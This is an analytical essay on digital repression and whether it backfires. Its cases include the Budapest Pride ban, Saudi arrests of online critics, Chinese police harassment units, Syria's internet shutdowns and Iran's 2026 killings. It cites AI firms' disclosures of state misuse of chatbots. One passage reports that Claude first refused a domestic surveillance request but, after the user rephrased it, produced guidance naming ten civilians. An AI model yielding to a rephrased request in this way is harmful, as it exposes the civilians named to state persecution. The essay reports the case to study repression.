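In March 2025, Hungary's parliament gave the police legal grounds to ban Budapest Pride, the city's annual LGBT march, and allowed them to use facial recognition to identify anyone who took part. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The police banned the march, but it went ahead on 28 June. The organizers estimated the crowd at up to 200,000, several times the size of any earlier year's. The police didn't stop people on the way or break up the march, and the following month they announced that they would not pursue participants. Instead, they questioned Budapest's mayor as a suspect, because the city had declared the march a municipal event.

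The government announced the threat publicly to deter people, and the surveys in China suggest that publicity is the way to make surveillance frightening. The threat failed partly because the punishment was small and the crowd was large. Facial recognition can identify marchers, but somebody still has to process each case. If the police could manage 5,000 fines and 5,000 people marched, each could expect to pay €500. If 150,000 marched, the chance of a fine would be 1 in 30, and the average cost would be about €17. The threat therefore works as long as people expect a small turnout, and fails once they expect a large one.

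Several things led people in Budapest to expect a large turnout. The ban gave them a date and a place, and it turned a march for LGBT rights into one for the right to assemble, which many more people cared about. The mayor's support suggested that attending might be legal. Dozens of members of the European Parliament promised to come. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said beforehand that the police would not use force, and with an election due the following spring, he had good reason to avoid pictures of officers dragging marchers away. All this strengthened the fourth step of backfire.

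The number of police mattered because issuing the fines took human labour. A government that issued protest fines automatically, as some now issue speeding fines, could punish 150,000 people almost as easily as 5,000. It would still have to collect the fines and handle appeals, and it would give 150,000 households the same grievance in the same week, as Uganda's government did with its social media tax.

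### When an early arrest becomes a moral shock

An arrest before a protest usually involves less violence and fewer witnesses than an attack on a crowd. But it is more plainly unjust in one respect, because the person hasn't done anything yet. This injustice moves people mostly when they can see it and the arrested person matters to them.

Moscow's police stopped known activists, whom much of the public already distrusted or had never heard of, and quickly released them. In Xinjiang, the detentions were far longer and crueller, but the government hid them and most of the country didn't identify with the victims. In both places, the arrests also removed or intimidated a large share of the people who might have organized a response.

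Early arrests help a government less once a movement has spread beyond the people on the government's lists. Delhi's police could take students out of a metro station without noticeably shrinking a crowd of tens of thousands, and other passengers could watch. Students are also easy to sympathize with. Families had gone into debt to prepare them for an exam that the authorities had failed to protect, which may be why the government itself asked the court to drop their cases.

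The greatest danger to a government making pre-emptive arrests is that someone dies in custody. In September 2022, Iran's morality police detained Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, over how she wore her headscarf. Such routine detentions normally ended within hours, but she collapsed in custody and died three days later, and her death set off months of nationwide protests. She hadn't been on her way to a demonstration, but someone arrested after a camera picks them out at a ticket barrier could also die in custody. Even if software makes the arrest quiet, the officers holding the person can still turn it into a moral shock.

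## Whether harassment silences critics without making martyrs

A government that harasses a critic instead of arresting her avoids the risk that she will die in custody. Whether harassment is a better way to silence critics than jail depends partly on how much jailing them would harm the government.

### Jailing well-known Saudis

Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, studied this with more than 300 million tweets and Google search data from 2010 to 2017. They identified 49 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned over what they did online, including clerics, Shia activists and women's rights campaigners. Of the 49, 36 still had active Twitter accounts. Arabic speakers rated samples of tweets from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive).

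| Group | After the arrests |
|---|---|
| 25 jailed critics whom the government had released | Fewer tweets for at least a year. Average tone towards the regime went from −0.7 to +0.15 in the first month, then turned negative again, though milder than before |
| About 30,000 of the jailed critics' followers | More criticism of the regime, but not consistently by a statistically significant amount |
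| 14 similar critics who stayed free | No significant change in how much they tweeted or in their tone |
| The Saudi public | Google searches for the jailed critics jumped, then soon fell back to their earlier level |

Prison deterred dissent among the people who were sent there. Calls for collective action fell from about 1.5% of their tweets to almost none. One activist who had praised the Arab Spring praised a television interview with Prince Mohammed bin Salman after his release.

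The arrests don't seem to have frightened anyone else, although some of the critics in the comparison group lived abroad and had less to fear. Pan and Siegel also found that each tweet by a released critic drew an average of 60 retweets in the year after release, up from 13 in the year before the arrest. They take this as a sign that ordinary users were not scared away. But the released critics had become milder, as had the retweets and replies they received, so the extra retweets were not necessarily dissent. Twitter was also becoming more popular in the region, which may explain part of the increase.

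These arrests therefore drew a burst of attention and perhaps some extra criticism. The data show no sign that they weakened the monarchy, so they did not backfire in the strict sense.

Pan and Siegel expect repression to provoke people mainly when it is public and its targets are prominent. If a government punishes ordinary users, their friends may realize that they are also at risk and go quiet. Harassment can be hard to see, and software makes it easy to use on people with few followers. The Saudi arrests are therefore poor evidence that harassment would provoke people.

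### Why a harassed critic seldom becomes a martyr

Governments can deny that they are behind harassment, but denial usually only delays exposure. In 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to threaten and silence dissidents in the United States. The delay can still be long enough for harassment to work, because a critic may give up before the proof comes out.

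The lack of a single event does more to prevent martyrdom. Someone who receives 50 abusive messages a day for two years gets 36,500 in all, but no single day gives journalists a story or supporters an anniversary to mark. Even if the whole campaign is exposed, there is mostly a total to report rather than an event.

Smears can also persist after they are exposed. Wang Dan, a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989, had faced an accusation of sexual abuse. A user whose account OpenAI later banned described how Chinese operators invented claims linking two other dissidents to the scandal. Proof of the fabrication would clear those two, but it would not settle the original accusation against Wang. Some readers will also remember the smear and never see the correction.

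Most individual acts of harassment are too minor to make the news, and a target who complains about one insult may look thin-skinned. But unlike a prisoner, she can save the messages and publish them together. Because harassment leaves her free to speak, the government needs her to give up before she makes her case.

### What harassment does to its targets

The most useful recent figures come from a survey that UN Women commissioned in late 2025. In *Tipping point*, Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries, mostly activists, journalists and other writers. Of these, 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work, and 41% had experienced offline abuse that they linked to it. A second report from the survey, also called *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), covers how the women reacted.

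| Group | Self-censor on social media | Self-censor at work | Targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 45% | 22% | 5% |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 43% | 20% | 8% |
| Writers and other public communicators | 50% | 26% | 10% |
| All women surveyed | 41% | 19% | 6% |

Women could choose more than one profession, so some appear in several rows. Among the 70% who had experienced online violence at work, nearly 60% reported censoring themselves because of it, assuming no one outside that group reported doing so.

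The sample was not random. UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists sent the survey through their own networks and those of partner groups, and recipients passed it on. Posetti and colleagues warn that the results don't represent all women in these professions. Women who had suffered abuse were probably more willing to answer, which would make the rates too high, but women whom abuse had driven out of public life were less likely to receive the survey. The share of women journalists who said they censored themselves on social media rose from 30% in a similar 2020 survey to 45% in 2025, though some of the rise may come from differences between the two samples.

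A quarter of the women had reported abuse to the police, but only 10% of those said that charges followed, or about one woman in 40 overall. About a quarter of those who went to the police said that officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects. This encouraged the silence that the harassers wanted.

One journalist and community organizer told the researchers that she had resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with the pressure, and that she was living on rice porridge. Another journalist told UN Women in *The goal is silence* (2026) that trolling makes you "question your own sense of integrity". Both women withdrew without an arrest that their supporters could protest against.

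The survey shows that many women believe abuse has made them quieter. It can't show how much quieter they are than similar women who escaped abuse, and the published figures don't separate abuse by governments from abuse by party supporters or strangers. The question was about abuse the women had experienced themselves, so the answers don't show how people react to seeing others abused. Pan and Siegel's reasoning suggests that onlookers might find the harassment of an ordinary person more frightening than the arrest of a celebrity, since it could more easily happen to them. But harassment is easier to endure than prison, and it is unknown which of these differences affects onlookers more.

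### A police unit's work reports

The most detailed description of a state-backed campaign comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked the model to polish reports on "cyber special operations". According to these reports, 300 operators worked in one province alone, and the units had more than 100 tactics. The reports described several campaigns against dissidents:

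- Operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian and photos of his gravestone. Voice of America had reported false claims of his death in 2023.
- They insulted the dissident Hui Bo on X until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. By November 2025, X had restricted his account, and lookalike accounts appeared above it in searches.
- They published private information about more than 20 dissidents on a website.
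- They posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law.

The user also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Officials who write reports for their superiors have reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI could confirm only part of the activity. At the end of November 2025, Hui and two other targets whose accounts OpenAI checked were still active on X.

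Few people seem to have noticed most of the posts. The user's unit reported a total of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure because the operators combine online manipulation with offline coercion. A threat can work if only its target reads it, and a false complaint only has to convince a platform's moderators. Smears need an audience, but it can be small. An employer who searches for a dissident's name may find a smear that hardly anyone has shared.

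The offline work still needed people. In China, the user reported, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online. Police might also make false accusations against a suspect to an employer or landlord. These acts are easier to witness than an anonymous message, so they partly undo the advantage of working online.

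### What AI adds

AI was not essential to much of this. The banned user mostly wanted help writing reports, and the online posts that OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its models. The unit claimed to use Chinese models on its own computers for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing posts, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

Language models make it easier to create fake personas. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes banned accounts whose users posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including mothers, students and clerks. These users sent friendly messages to a former Chinese police officer on YouTube, encouraging him to criticize American failures. Earl would call this channelling, since it steers a critic towards another subject without attacking him. The same users asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying,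 a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks. OpenAI found little engagement with most of the posts it identified.

Models can also help officials track exiles. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to research critics and plan surveillance. In 2026 another banned user asked ChatGPT to design a system to collect posts by "key persons" and send alerts. It gave general advice about storing data but none about collecting it.

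*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) analyses similar cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. It argues that AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and programmers this work used to need, according to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese summary on the website anoni.net. A model can compile a file on an exile that includes the person's friends, politics, location and weaknesses. In one case, operators had prepared more than 255 fake accounts, apparently for later use. In another, operators planned mass complaints against journalists at an exile news outlet. Anthropic did not report that they carried out the plan, or that any of this surveillance led to a physical attack.

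Model refusals gave only partial protection. In one domestic surveillance case, Claude at first refused to write a report, but after the user rephrased the request it produced guidance that named ten civilians. Another system ran entirely on local models, so Anthropic could ban the accounts but not shut the system down. Google and Apple warn their users about state-backed attacks, but people whom an official profiles with a chatbot may never find out, because they may have no account with the company that runs it.

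Sexual deepfakes, fake images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual acts, may change harassment more than fake accounts do. They are an unusually effective smear because a victim can't show the evidence without spreading it further, whereas a protester can show a bruised face. Proof that the image is fake clears the victim, but she may still prefer not to discuss it in public. Posetti and colleagues cite an estimate that a single app had produced more than three million "nudified" images by January 2026. Most of the people who make such images probably have no connection with any government, so a government that does use them can easily deny it.

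### When exposure hurt the harassers

In late 2010, WikiLeaks published secret US diplomatic cables. American officials condemned WikiLeaks, and companies including Amazon and PayPal stopped serving it. Online activists calling themselves Anonymous attacked some of the companies' websites, and other supporters copied the WikiLeaks site to keep it available. Beyer and Earl (2014), in *The Dynamics of Backlash Online*, use this case to define "net backlash", which occurs when the bystanders whom repression draws into a conflict outnumber the active participants it deters. They argue that backlash is very likely when anyone represses internet activism.

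That conclusion probably doesn't extend to covert harassment. The pressure on WikiLeaks was public, WikiLeaks was already famous, and supporters could help without leaving home. If a secret campaign makes 20 critics give up, more than 20 new ones have to join for the number of critics to grow, which is unlikely while the campaign stays secret. The change in the number of critics may also understate the government's gain, since a well-known critic is hard to replace.

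Some harassed critics gain support. In 2016 the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa published an investigation of fake accounts that supported President Rodrigo Duterte, and received heavy abuse. She kept reporting on the people behind it and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. But by then the police had arrested her twice and a court had convicted her of libel, and these open acts probably did more than the abuse to make her known abroad. Duterte remained popular until his term ended in 2022, and voters elected his daughter vice-president that year.

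Online trolls also abused the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but this attracted little attention abroad until Saudi agents murdered him in Istanbul in 2018. The murder made him a martyr and led many people to read about the trolls. Even then, Mohammed bin Salman remained crown prince, although US intelligence concluded that he had approved the operation.

Pressure on the people who host exiles is easier to expose than anonymous messages to the exiles themselves, who often have no name or place to report. In August 2026 the Buenos Aires city legislature cancelled the venue for a human rights conference after the Chinese ambassador complained about Uyghur speakers. The conference went ahead anyway, and Pousadela (2026), in *Transnational Repression*, could name the official and the place.

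OpenAI's disclosures helped the targets. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* treats the February report as confirmation of what overseas dissidents had experienced for years. But the disclosures seem unlikely to have hurt the Chinese government much at home, where its firewall blocks X and censors can remove the news. The outrage was mostly abroad, among people whose support Beijing does not depend on. OpenAI also has its own reasons to publicize such cases, since it presents American AI as the democratic alternative to China's.

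Researchers have very little causal evidence on how harassment affects support for a government. According to Smithey and Kurtz, Beyer and Earl's *Backfire online* (2018) recommends studying the effects of repression separately for individuals, networks, organizations, movements and bystanders. Pan and Siegel covered several of these groups and found different effects on each. Most evidence on harassment covers only individual targets and consists largely of their own accounts and their harassers' boasts.

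Leaked work reports could allow a better study, because they sometimes show whom a unit attacked and when. Researchers could compare those critics' posts with those of similar critics the unit left alone. They could also tell some survey respondents about a smear campaign and measure whether they approve of the government less, as the Chinese experiments did with surveillance. Comparing posts would still miss anyone who had deleted an account, just as Pan and Siegel had to leave out 13 of their 49 jailed critics. Repression may have silenced these people most completely.

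## Whether digitally controlled regimes use less violence or last longer

Governments that harass critics online usually also censor, watch and arrest people. Rulers care most about whether these tools together reduce the need to shoot and torture people and keep the regime in power longer.

### Comparing dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) is the broadest test. It uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which experts rate how each country's government behaves. The paper combines six of these ratings into one score for digital repression. They cover censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and running state-controlled alternatives to popular platforms.

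They then looked at what happened in dictatorships between 2001 and 2017 as this score rose. The table shows the effect of a one-unit rise, slightly more than a standard deviation.

| Outcome | Usual level | Change after a one-unit rise |
|---|---|---|
| At least one protest in a year | 58% | 4–6 points lower |
| Number of protests | – | 6–10% lower |
| Torture and political killings | – | Higher |
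| Regime collapse in a year, comparing different regimes | 3.7% | About 1.3 points lower, but only by one of three statistical methods |
| Regime collapse in a year, comparing each regime with itself over time | 3.7% | Close to zero |

The protest results come from comparing each dictatorship with itself over time, accounting for population size, the leader's years in office, the government's technical capacity and citizens' use of online news. The effect is modest. A dictatorship that made much heavier use of digital controls could expect protests in about 53 years out of 100 instead of 58.

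When digital repression increased, protest fell, as the case for quiet repression predicts, but violence rose. The rise in violence remained when Frantz and colleagues left out years of civil war, and digital repression tended to increase before violence did. A political crisis could still cause both increases, if a frightened government first blocks websites and then starts torturing people.

Frantz and colleagues take this as support for their argument about more precise targeting. They cite Egypt, where the government hacked dissidents' phones and used what it found to arrest at least 33 opposition figures. But the V-Dem index measures how much a government tortures and kills without recording who the victims were, so while it can show that digital tools don't replace violence, it can't show that fewer bystanders get hurt.

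### Why the effect on survival is so hard to see

When Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, more digital repression made no detectable difference to its chance of collapse. The typical dictatorship has lasted almost 25 years since 2000, up from about ten between 1946 and 2000, and regimes that survived from 2000 to 2017 used much more digital repression than those that fell. But rich, well-organized dictatorships can both buy more software and survive longer for other reasons.

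The study could hardly have detected a realistic effect, so this result doesn't show that the tools are useless. Protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell in this period, so they account for about 0.9 percentage points of the 3.7% yearly risk of collapse. If digital repression prevents about one protest year in twelve, and those protests would have been as dangerous to the regime as the rest, the yearly risk falls by less than a tenth of a point. The data include only 41 collapses, far too few to reveal a change that small.

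The larger figure in the table, a drop of 1.3 points, is doubtful for the same reason. It exceeds the entire risk from protest, so preventing protests can't plausibly explain it. Digital tools might also protect rulers from their own officials. Frantz and colleagues say China monitors its officials partly by not deleting posts about local corruption. But the likelier explanation for the drop is that sturdier regimes use more of these tools.

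The data also end before most governments had facial recognition, and crude internet shutdowns count towards the score. I found no study that repeats the survival test with newer data.

### Fewer prisoners or more

Later research has mostly studied violence, and its results conflict. Xu (2020), the political scientist behind the dormitory experiment, compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods after acquiring the systems. Xu argues that rulers who can't identify their opponents have to keep everyone content, for example with better services. Once they can identify their opponents, they can arrest those few and spend less on services for everyone else.

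Evidence from East Germany suggests that surveillance can reduce political imprisonment. *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert 2023) compares counties using Stasi records from the 1980s. Where the Stasi had more informers for each person under watch, it imprisoned fewer people for political crimes the following year. The true reduction may be larger, because the Stasi tended to send informers to restless places, where more political prisoners would be expected.

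The Stasi also made more use of what it called "decomposition" in counties with more informers. Agents sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, spread rumours that a dissident was an informer, ruined careers, and broke into flats to move or remove things so that residents would doubt themselves. This was an early form of the harassment that Chinese police units now carry out online. The link between informers and decomposition was weaker than the link with imprisonment, and it disappeared in some of Steinert's checks.

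Steinert offers a way to reconcile the two results. Some governments arrest anyone they suspect, because they fear missing an opponent more than they fear punishing the innocent. Better information lets these governments clear suspects, so they make fewer arrests. Other governments arrest only people they are sure about, and better information gives them more people to arrest. In terms of the calibration dilemma, the first kind sets a low threshold for arrest and the second a high one.

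Digital surveillance can make repression more selective only if the information is good. In Xinjiang, officials had enormous amounts of data but still detained thousands of harmless people. Officials can't learn from a record of unusual electricity use that a man is harmless, as the Stasi could from an informer who had known him for years.

Steinert also notes that only North Korea has had a denser network of informers than East Germany. The findings may not apply to governments that know less about their citizens. Despite the Stasi's knowledge, the regime collapsed in 1989, a year after his data end.

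A regime's past also seems to matter. Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies*, examined 83 non-democratic regimes for combinations of conditions that led to a lot of covert repression. One combination paired digital technology with a history of open repression, while two others involved no digital technology. This fits the argument that surveillance in Russia works partly because people remember Soviet violence. It also suggests that software is more useful to a government that people already fear.

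### Syria

The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied how the Syrian government's killing changed as it switched internet access on and off during the civil war. In *Repression Technology* (2020), she argues that leaving the internet on let the government read what people wrote and find the individuals it wanted, while turning it off made organizing harder for the opposition but deprived the government of that information.

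Gohdes sorted tens of thousands of records of killings by the Syrian government into targeted killings, where the government had picked out the victim, and indiscriminate ones. A larger share were targeted where people had internet access, and a larger share were indiscriminate where the government slowed or cut the connection. Internet access mattered most in areas that the government did not fully control. The government relied less on digital surveillance where it had its own people on the ground.

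The government may have cut internet connections in places it already intended to shell, so the shutdowns need not have caused the indiscriminate killing. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy brief, Gohdes herself argues that large shutdowns were part of planned offensives. Records may also be poorer where the internet is down, which could make a targeted killing look random. But it is hard to dispute her main conclusion that the Syrian government used software and mass violence together.

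Syria's President Assad stayed in power for more than 13 years after the first protests, with a great deal of help from Russia and Iran. His government fell in December 2024 after a rebel offensive of less than two weeks, during which much of his army stopped fighting.

Myanmar's generals have had less success with shutdowns. After their coup in February 2021, they repeatedly cut the internet and blocked Facebook. Fulcrum's *When digital repression backfires* argues that the blackouts hardened opposition to the junta and drove its opponents to encrypted apps and satellite internet, and that the generals still lacked control after four years of civil war. The coup and the killings that followed would have hardened opposition anyway, so the blackouts were not the only cause.

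In November 2019, Iran cut off internet access for almost the whole country for about a week while security forces suppressed protests with mass killing. Gohdes thinks the shutdown served to hide the violence and to make witnesses censor themselves even after the connection returned. Iran combined a shutdown with mass killing again in 2026, on a much larger scale.

### Cameras and the headscarf in Iran

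The protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in custody in September 2022 lasted for months. A United Nations fact-finding mission later reported that security forces had killed as many as 551 people. The protests died down, but many women stopped covering their hair in public.

The government turned to automated methods. From April 2023 the police used street cameras to identify unveiled women and sent them warnings by text message. Police and approved volunteers could use a mobile app called Nazer to report the number plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman. The owner received a text, and after repeated reports the police could impound the car.

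This closely fit the argument for quiet repression, since sending a text message doesn't risk another death like Amini's, as forcing a woman into a van does. The cameras did not cause a new uprising over the headscarf, but they didn't restore obedience either. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the technology was failing even before 2026, as women kept asserting their rights in public. In December 2024 the authorities shelved a harsher headscarf law that parliament had already passed.

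The likely reason, which also defeated the ban on Budapest Pride, is that people still have to carry out the punishments, in this case by impounding cars and closing cafés that serve unveiled women. Everyone on the street can also see how many others are disobeying, which makes the headscarf rule unusually hard to enforce quietly.

### The killings of January 2026

On 28 December 2025, as Iran's currency collapsed, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops in protest. The government had long counted on the bazaar merchants' support. Demonstrations spread within days and turned against the regime. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) refers to tens of thousands of protesters, while Anastasopoulos and Lian write of millions, in all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution.

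On 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet, and over the next two days security forces fired live ammunition at crowds. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that foreign Shia militias took part.

Estimates of the number killed differ by a factor of ten:

- The Iranian government acknowledged 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces, and blamed "terrorists" for many of them.
- HRANA, an Iranian human rights group based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 by February and was still checking thousands of others.
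- Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. Two officials at Iran's health ministry gave Time magazine a similar figure.

The government had a strong incentive to give a low number. HRANA's total is a minimum because HRANA has to verify each death, and the blackout slowed this work. The highest figures rely on officials whose claims outsiders can't check. But even the government's count is more than five times the UN's figure for 2022.

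The cameras evidently did not prevent the uprising, and Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence rather than technological control. That is mostly right, but the shutdown was also a form of digital repression and helped make the violence effective. Surveillance was more useful afterwards, when the police were looking for particular people.

### Why the regime did not fall at once

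The killings met most of the conditions that researchers expect to cause backfire. There were many victims, most seem to have been unarmed, and many Iranians already hated the government. The first three steps took place, although the blackout delayed the news and the government blamed foreign agents.

The process failed at the last two steps, as it had in China in 1989. Without the internet, people in one city couldn't tell whether anyone elsewhere would go out again, and a wrong guess could now get them killed. The security forces obeyed orders, and foreign militiamen had no relatives in the crowd. The best-known opposition leaders were in prison or abroad, so there was little organization to turn anger into a plan.

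Seven weeks later, on 28 February, American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and started a war. The strikes also hit police and intelligence sites, which should have helped the opposition, but the war let officials treat protesters as enemy agents. The war made the test impossible to interpret, because nobody can say how January's anger would have developed without it.

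The regime has since made its repression more public, except for the mass killing it had tried to hide. According to Reuters, state television and websites constantly show video confessions, re-enactments of alleged treason and news of executions. On 8 November the judiciary announced that it had hanged three men over the January protests, accusing them of carrying out operations for Israel (Rad, 2026, *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*). A rights group counted at least 121 death sentences over the protests. HRANA counted at least 2,003 executions of all kinds in the year to October, up 29%, according to Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026).

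Iran's handling of violence complicates Martin's argument that rulers hide cruelty because open cruelty doesn't keep people afraid. The government hid the shooting of crowds but publicized its punishment of individuals. It could use a trial to portray the victim as a traitor, but a video of soldiers firing into a street supports the victims' account.

Iran has also used quiet methods, mostly against people it can't reach. Zahra, a 23-year-old student in Istanbul, had posted support for the protesters on Instagram. Officers told her family that they would arrest her mother unless Zahra deleted the posts. Gooya News' *شکار معترضان در داخل و خارج از ایران* (2026), a Persian summary of the Reuters investigation, reports that the officers also showed her father a file of about 500 pages on her online activity and a list of his property, which they threatened to confiscate. Zahra had only a modest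 following, and before software, few secret services would have spent the time to compile 500 pages on someone like her.

Many Iranians told Reuters that the fear is working. Radio Svoboda's *«Змусити мовчати, придушити, стратити»* reported that fear and persecution grew even after a framework deal between Iran and the United States. In September the Iranian government invited loyalists to use an online portal to inform on dissidents abroad, according to The National's *Iran begins new push to 'identify and punish traitors' living abroad* (2026).

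Protest has continued on a small scale. On 16 September, the fourth anniversary of Amini's death, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their shops while security forces deployed around them, according to videos and messages in Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026). Hakam's *Iran Records at Least 48 Protest Actions in October 2026* (2026) found that pensioners led that month's demonstrations. Miller's *From Retirees to Truck Drivers, Iran's Economic Protests* (2026) described protests by retirees, workers and truck drivers at the start of December as a challenge to the entire regime. Both articles appeared in Iran News Update, an outlet aligned with the exiled opposition, which has reason to present economic protests as a challenge to the regime.

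By December 2026 the regime was still in power and its opponents were weaker than they had been in early January, so the killings had not backfired in the strict sense. They may still do so. In 1978 the Shah's troops also shot protesters, and mourners returned to the streets at forty-day intervals. He fled in January 1979, a year after the first killings, but by then his soldiers had begun to desert.

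### How hidden discontent surfaces

Few people expected the Shah to fall, and even fewer expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to collapse in 1989. Kuran's idea of preference falsification explains why such revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who make them. People who hate the government will say so only when enough others do, because a crowd makes it safer and silence starts to feel shameful. The number they need varies from person to person.

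In a hypothetical town of 100 people who all hate the government, one person would protest alone, another would join one protester, another would join two, and so on up to the person who needs to see 99. If the first person protests, the rest follow one by one. But if the police frighten the person who needed one companion into needing two, the first person protests alone. The town then looks loyal, though a poll answered honestly would find the same hatred in both cases.

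The example shows how police can prevent a large protest by stopping a few people at a metro station, if those people would have gone first. The resulting calm can be fragile, because anything that makes a few people braver, such as a bank failure or a rumour that the army is wavering, can bring out many others at once. The same would apply to Xu's students, whom monitoring discouraged mainly by making them expect fewer people to protest with them.

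Kuran's theory explains surprises better than it predicts them. Most people in a quiet dictatorship may dislike some policies, approve of others and not want to risk anything, so a lack of protest does not necessarily mean that a revolution is coming. Iran in 2026 is also an imperfect example, because its government had known since at least 2022 that millions of people were angry. But it could not know when they would act, because they did not know themselves.

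### What rulers can learn from their data

Frantz and colleagues argue that rulers can use technology to detect discontent that people hide. Software can scan millions of posts and find a complaint before it spreads, and the government can then address the complaint or arrest the people behind it. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that the Chinese government uses digital tools to anticipate events that could trigger unrest. Xu's theory of targeted repression also assumes that surveillance reveals people's true feelings about the regime.

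Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that a system trained on a frightened population learns from signals that people have censored or disguised. If everyone praises the government online, a better model will measure that praise more accurately but won't reveal what people really think.

Both claims are partly right because some data are easier to fake than others. Anyone can post a patriotic slogan, but it is much harder to go years without ever searching for a banned name, visiting a critical friend or complaining in a private message. A government that secretly monitors such behaviour can learn a lot, but only while people believe they are unobserved. Advertising the surveillance deters people but also leads them to disguise this behaviour, so a ruler can't have both full deterrence and fully reliable data.

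The people whose views rulers most need to know are also the quickest to hide them. Karpa (2026) ran a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and found that reminding them of surveillance made them censor themselves. The effect came from people who followed foreign media. According to *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, this supports the view that surveillance and repression reinforce each other, since surveillance also signals that the state can punish. If the same happens outside surveys, a government that monitors its critics will gradually hear less from the best-informed ones, and opinion will appear to be improving in its data.

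A ruler who knew everyone's opinions perfectly would still not know when people will protest. In the imaginary town, the government could know that all 100 residents hated it and still not know whether one protester would bring out nobody or everybody. It would need to know how many others would have to be protesting before each resident joined, and most people do not know their own number until they face the choice.

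### Obedience that wears off

Surveillance may also lose some of its effect as people get used to it. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) compared how people in China behaved before and after two pilot surveillance projects began, using two national social surveys that happened to coincide with the projects' introduction. New surveillance made people noticeably more compliant at first, but the effect faded, and strengthening the surveillance did not bring it back.

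Chen and Zhan think that people at first regulate their own behaviour and monitor each other, but later reassess the risk. Someone who breaks a minor rule in front of a camera and faces no consequences learns that nobody is watching, or that nobody cares. The unveiled women in Tehran are a similar case. But the study is about everyday compliance, and people who stop worrying about cameras when they break minor rules may still fear them at a political protest, where the punishment is far worse.

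If resentment of surveillance fades along with fear of it, as Chen and Zhan think it may, old cameras would do little to provoke or frighten people. They would still identify faces, so most of their long-term benefit to a government would come from helping it make arrests. This would still require police and regular punishments harsh enough to keep the threat believable.

### Rising protest in China

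China has the most advanced system of digital control in the world, and Carrozza and colleagues report that recorded protests there have continued to rise as that control has deepened. The counts come from the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organization Freedom House that collects reports of protests from news, social media and civil society groups. Kevin Slaten, one of Carrozza's co-authors, has led the monitor's research, so he knows the data well but is not a neutral judge of its value.

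Most of these protests concern unpaid wages, seized land, unfinished homes, pollution or local corruption, which surveillance does not resolve. People also organize through workplaces and neighbourhoods, where they already know each other and share the same complaint. The White Paper protests were unusual because strangers in many cities made political demands at once.

A rising number of protests doesn't show that surveillance has failed. If an economic slump would have increased protests from 100 to 150, but surveillance prevented a quarter of those 150, the number would still rise to about 112. A quarter is the fraction by which *AI-tocracy* found that facial recognition weakened the effect of favourable weather on protests. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some protests.

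Records also miss some protests. The number of recorded protests can rise because more people film them or because researchers get better at finding the videos. It can fall because censors delete the videos faster, even if people protest as much as before.

The Chinese government may tolerate many of these protests. Beijing can learn from a wage dispute which employers and local officials are causing trouble, and it can do so more reliably than from a survey that people are afraid to answer. If so, a rising number of small protests could even help the regime last, as long as they stay local and the police keep the organizers from meeting each other.
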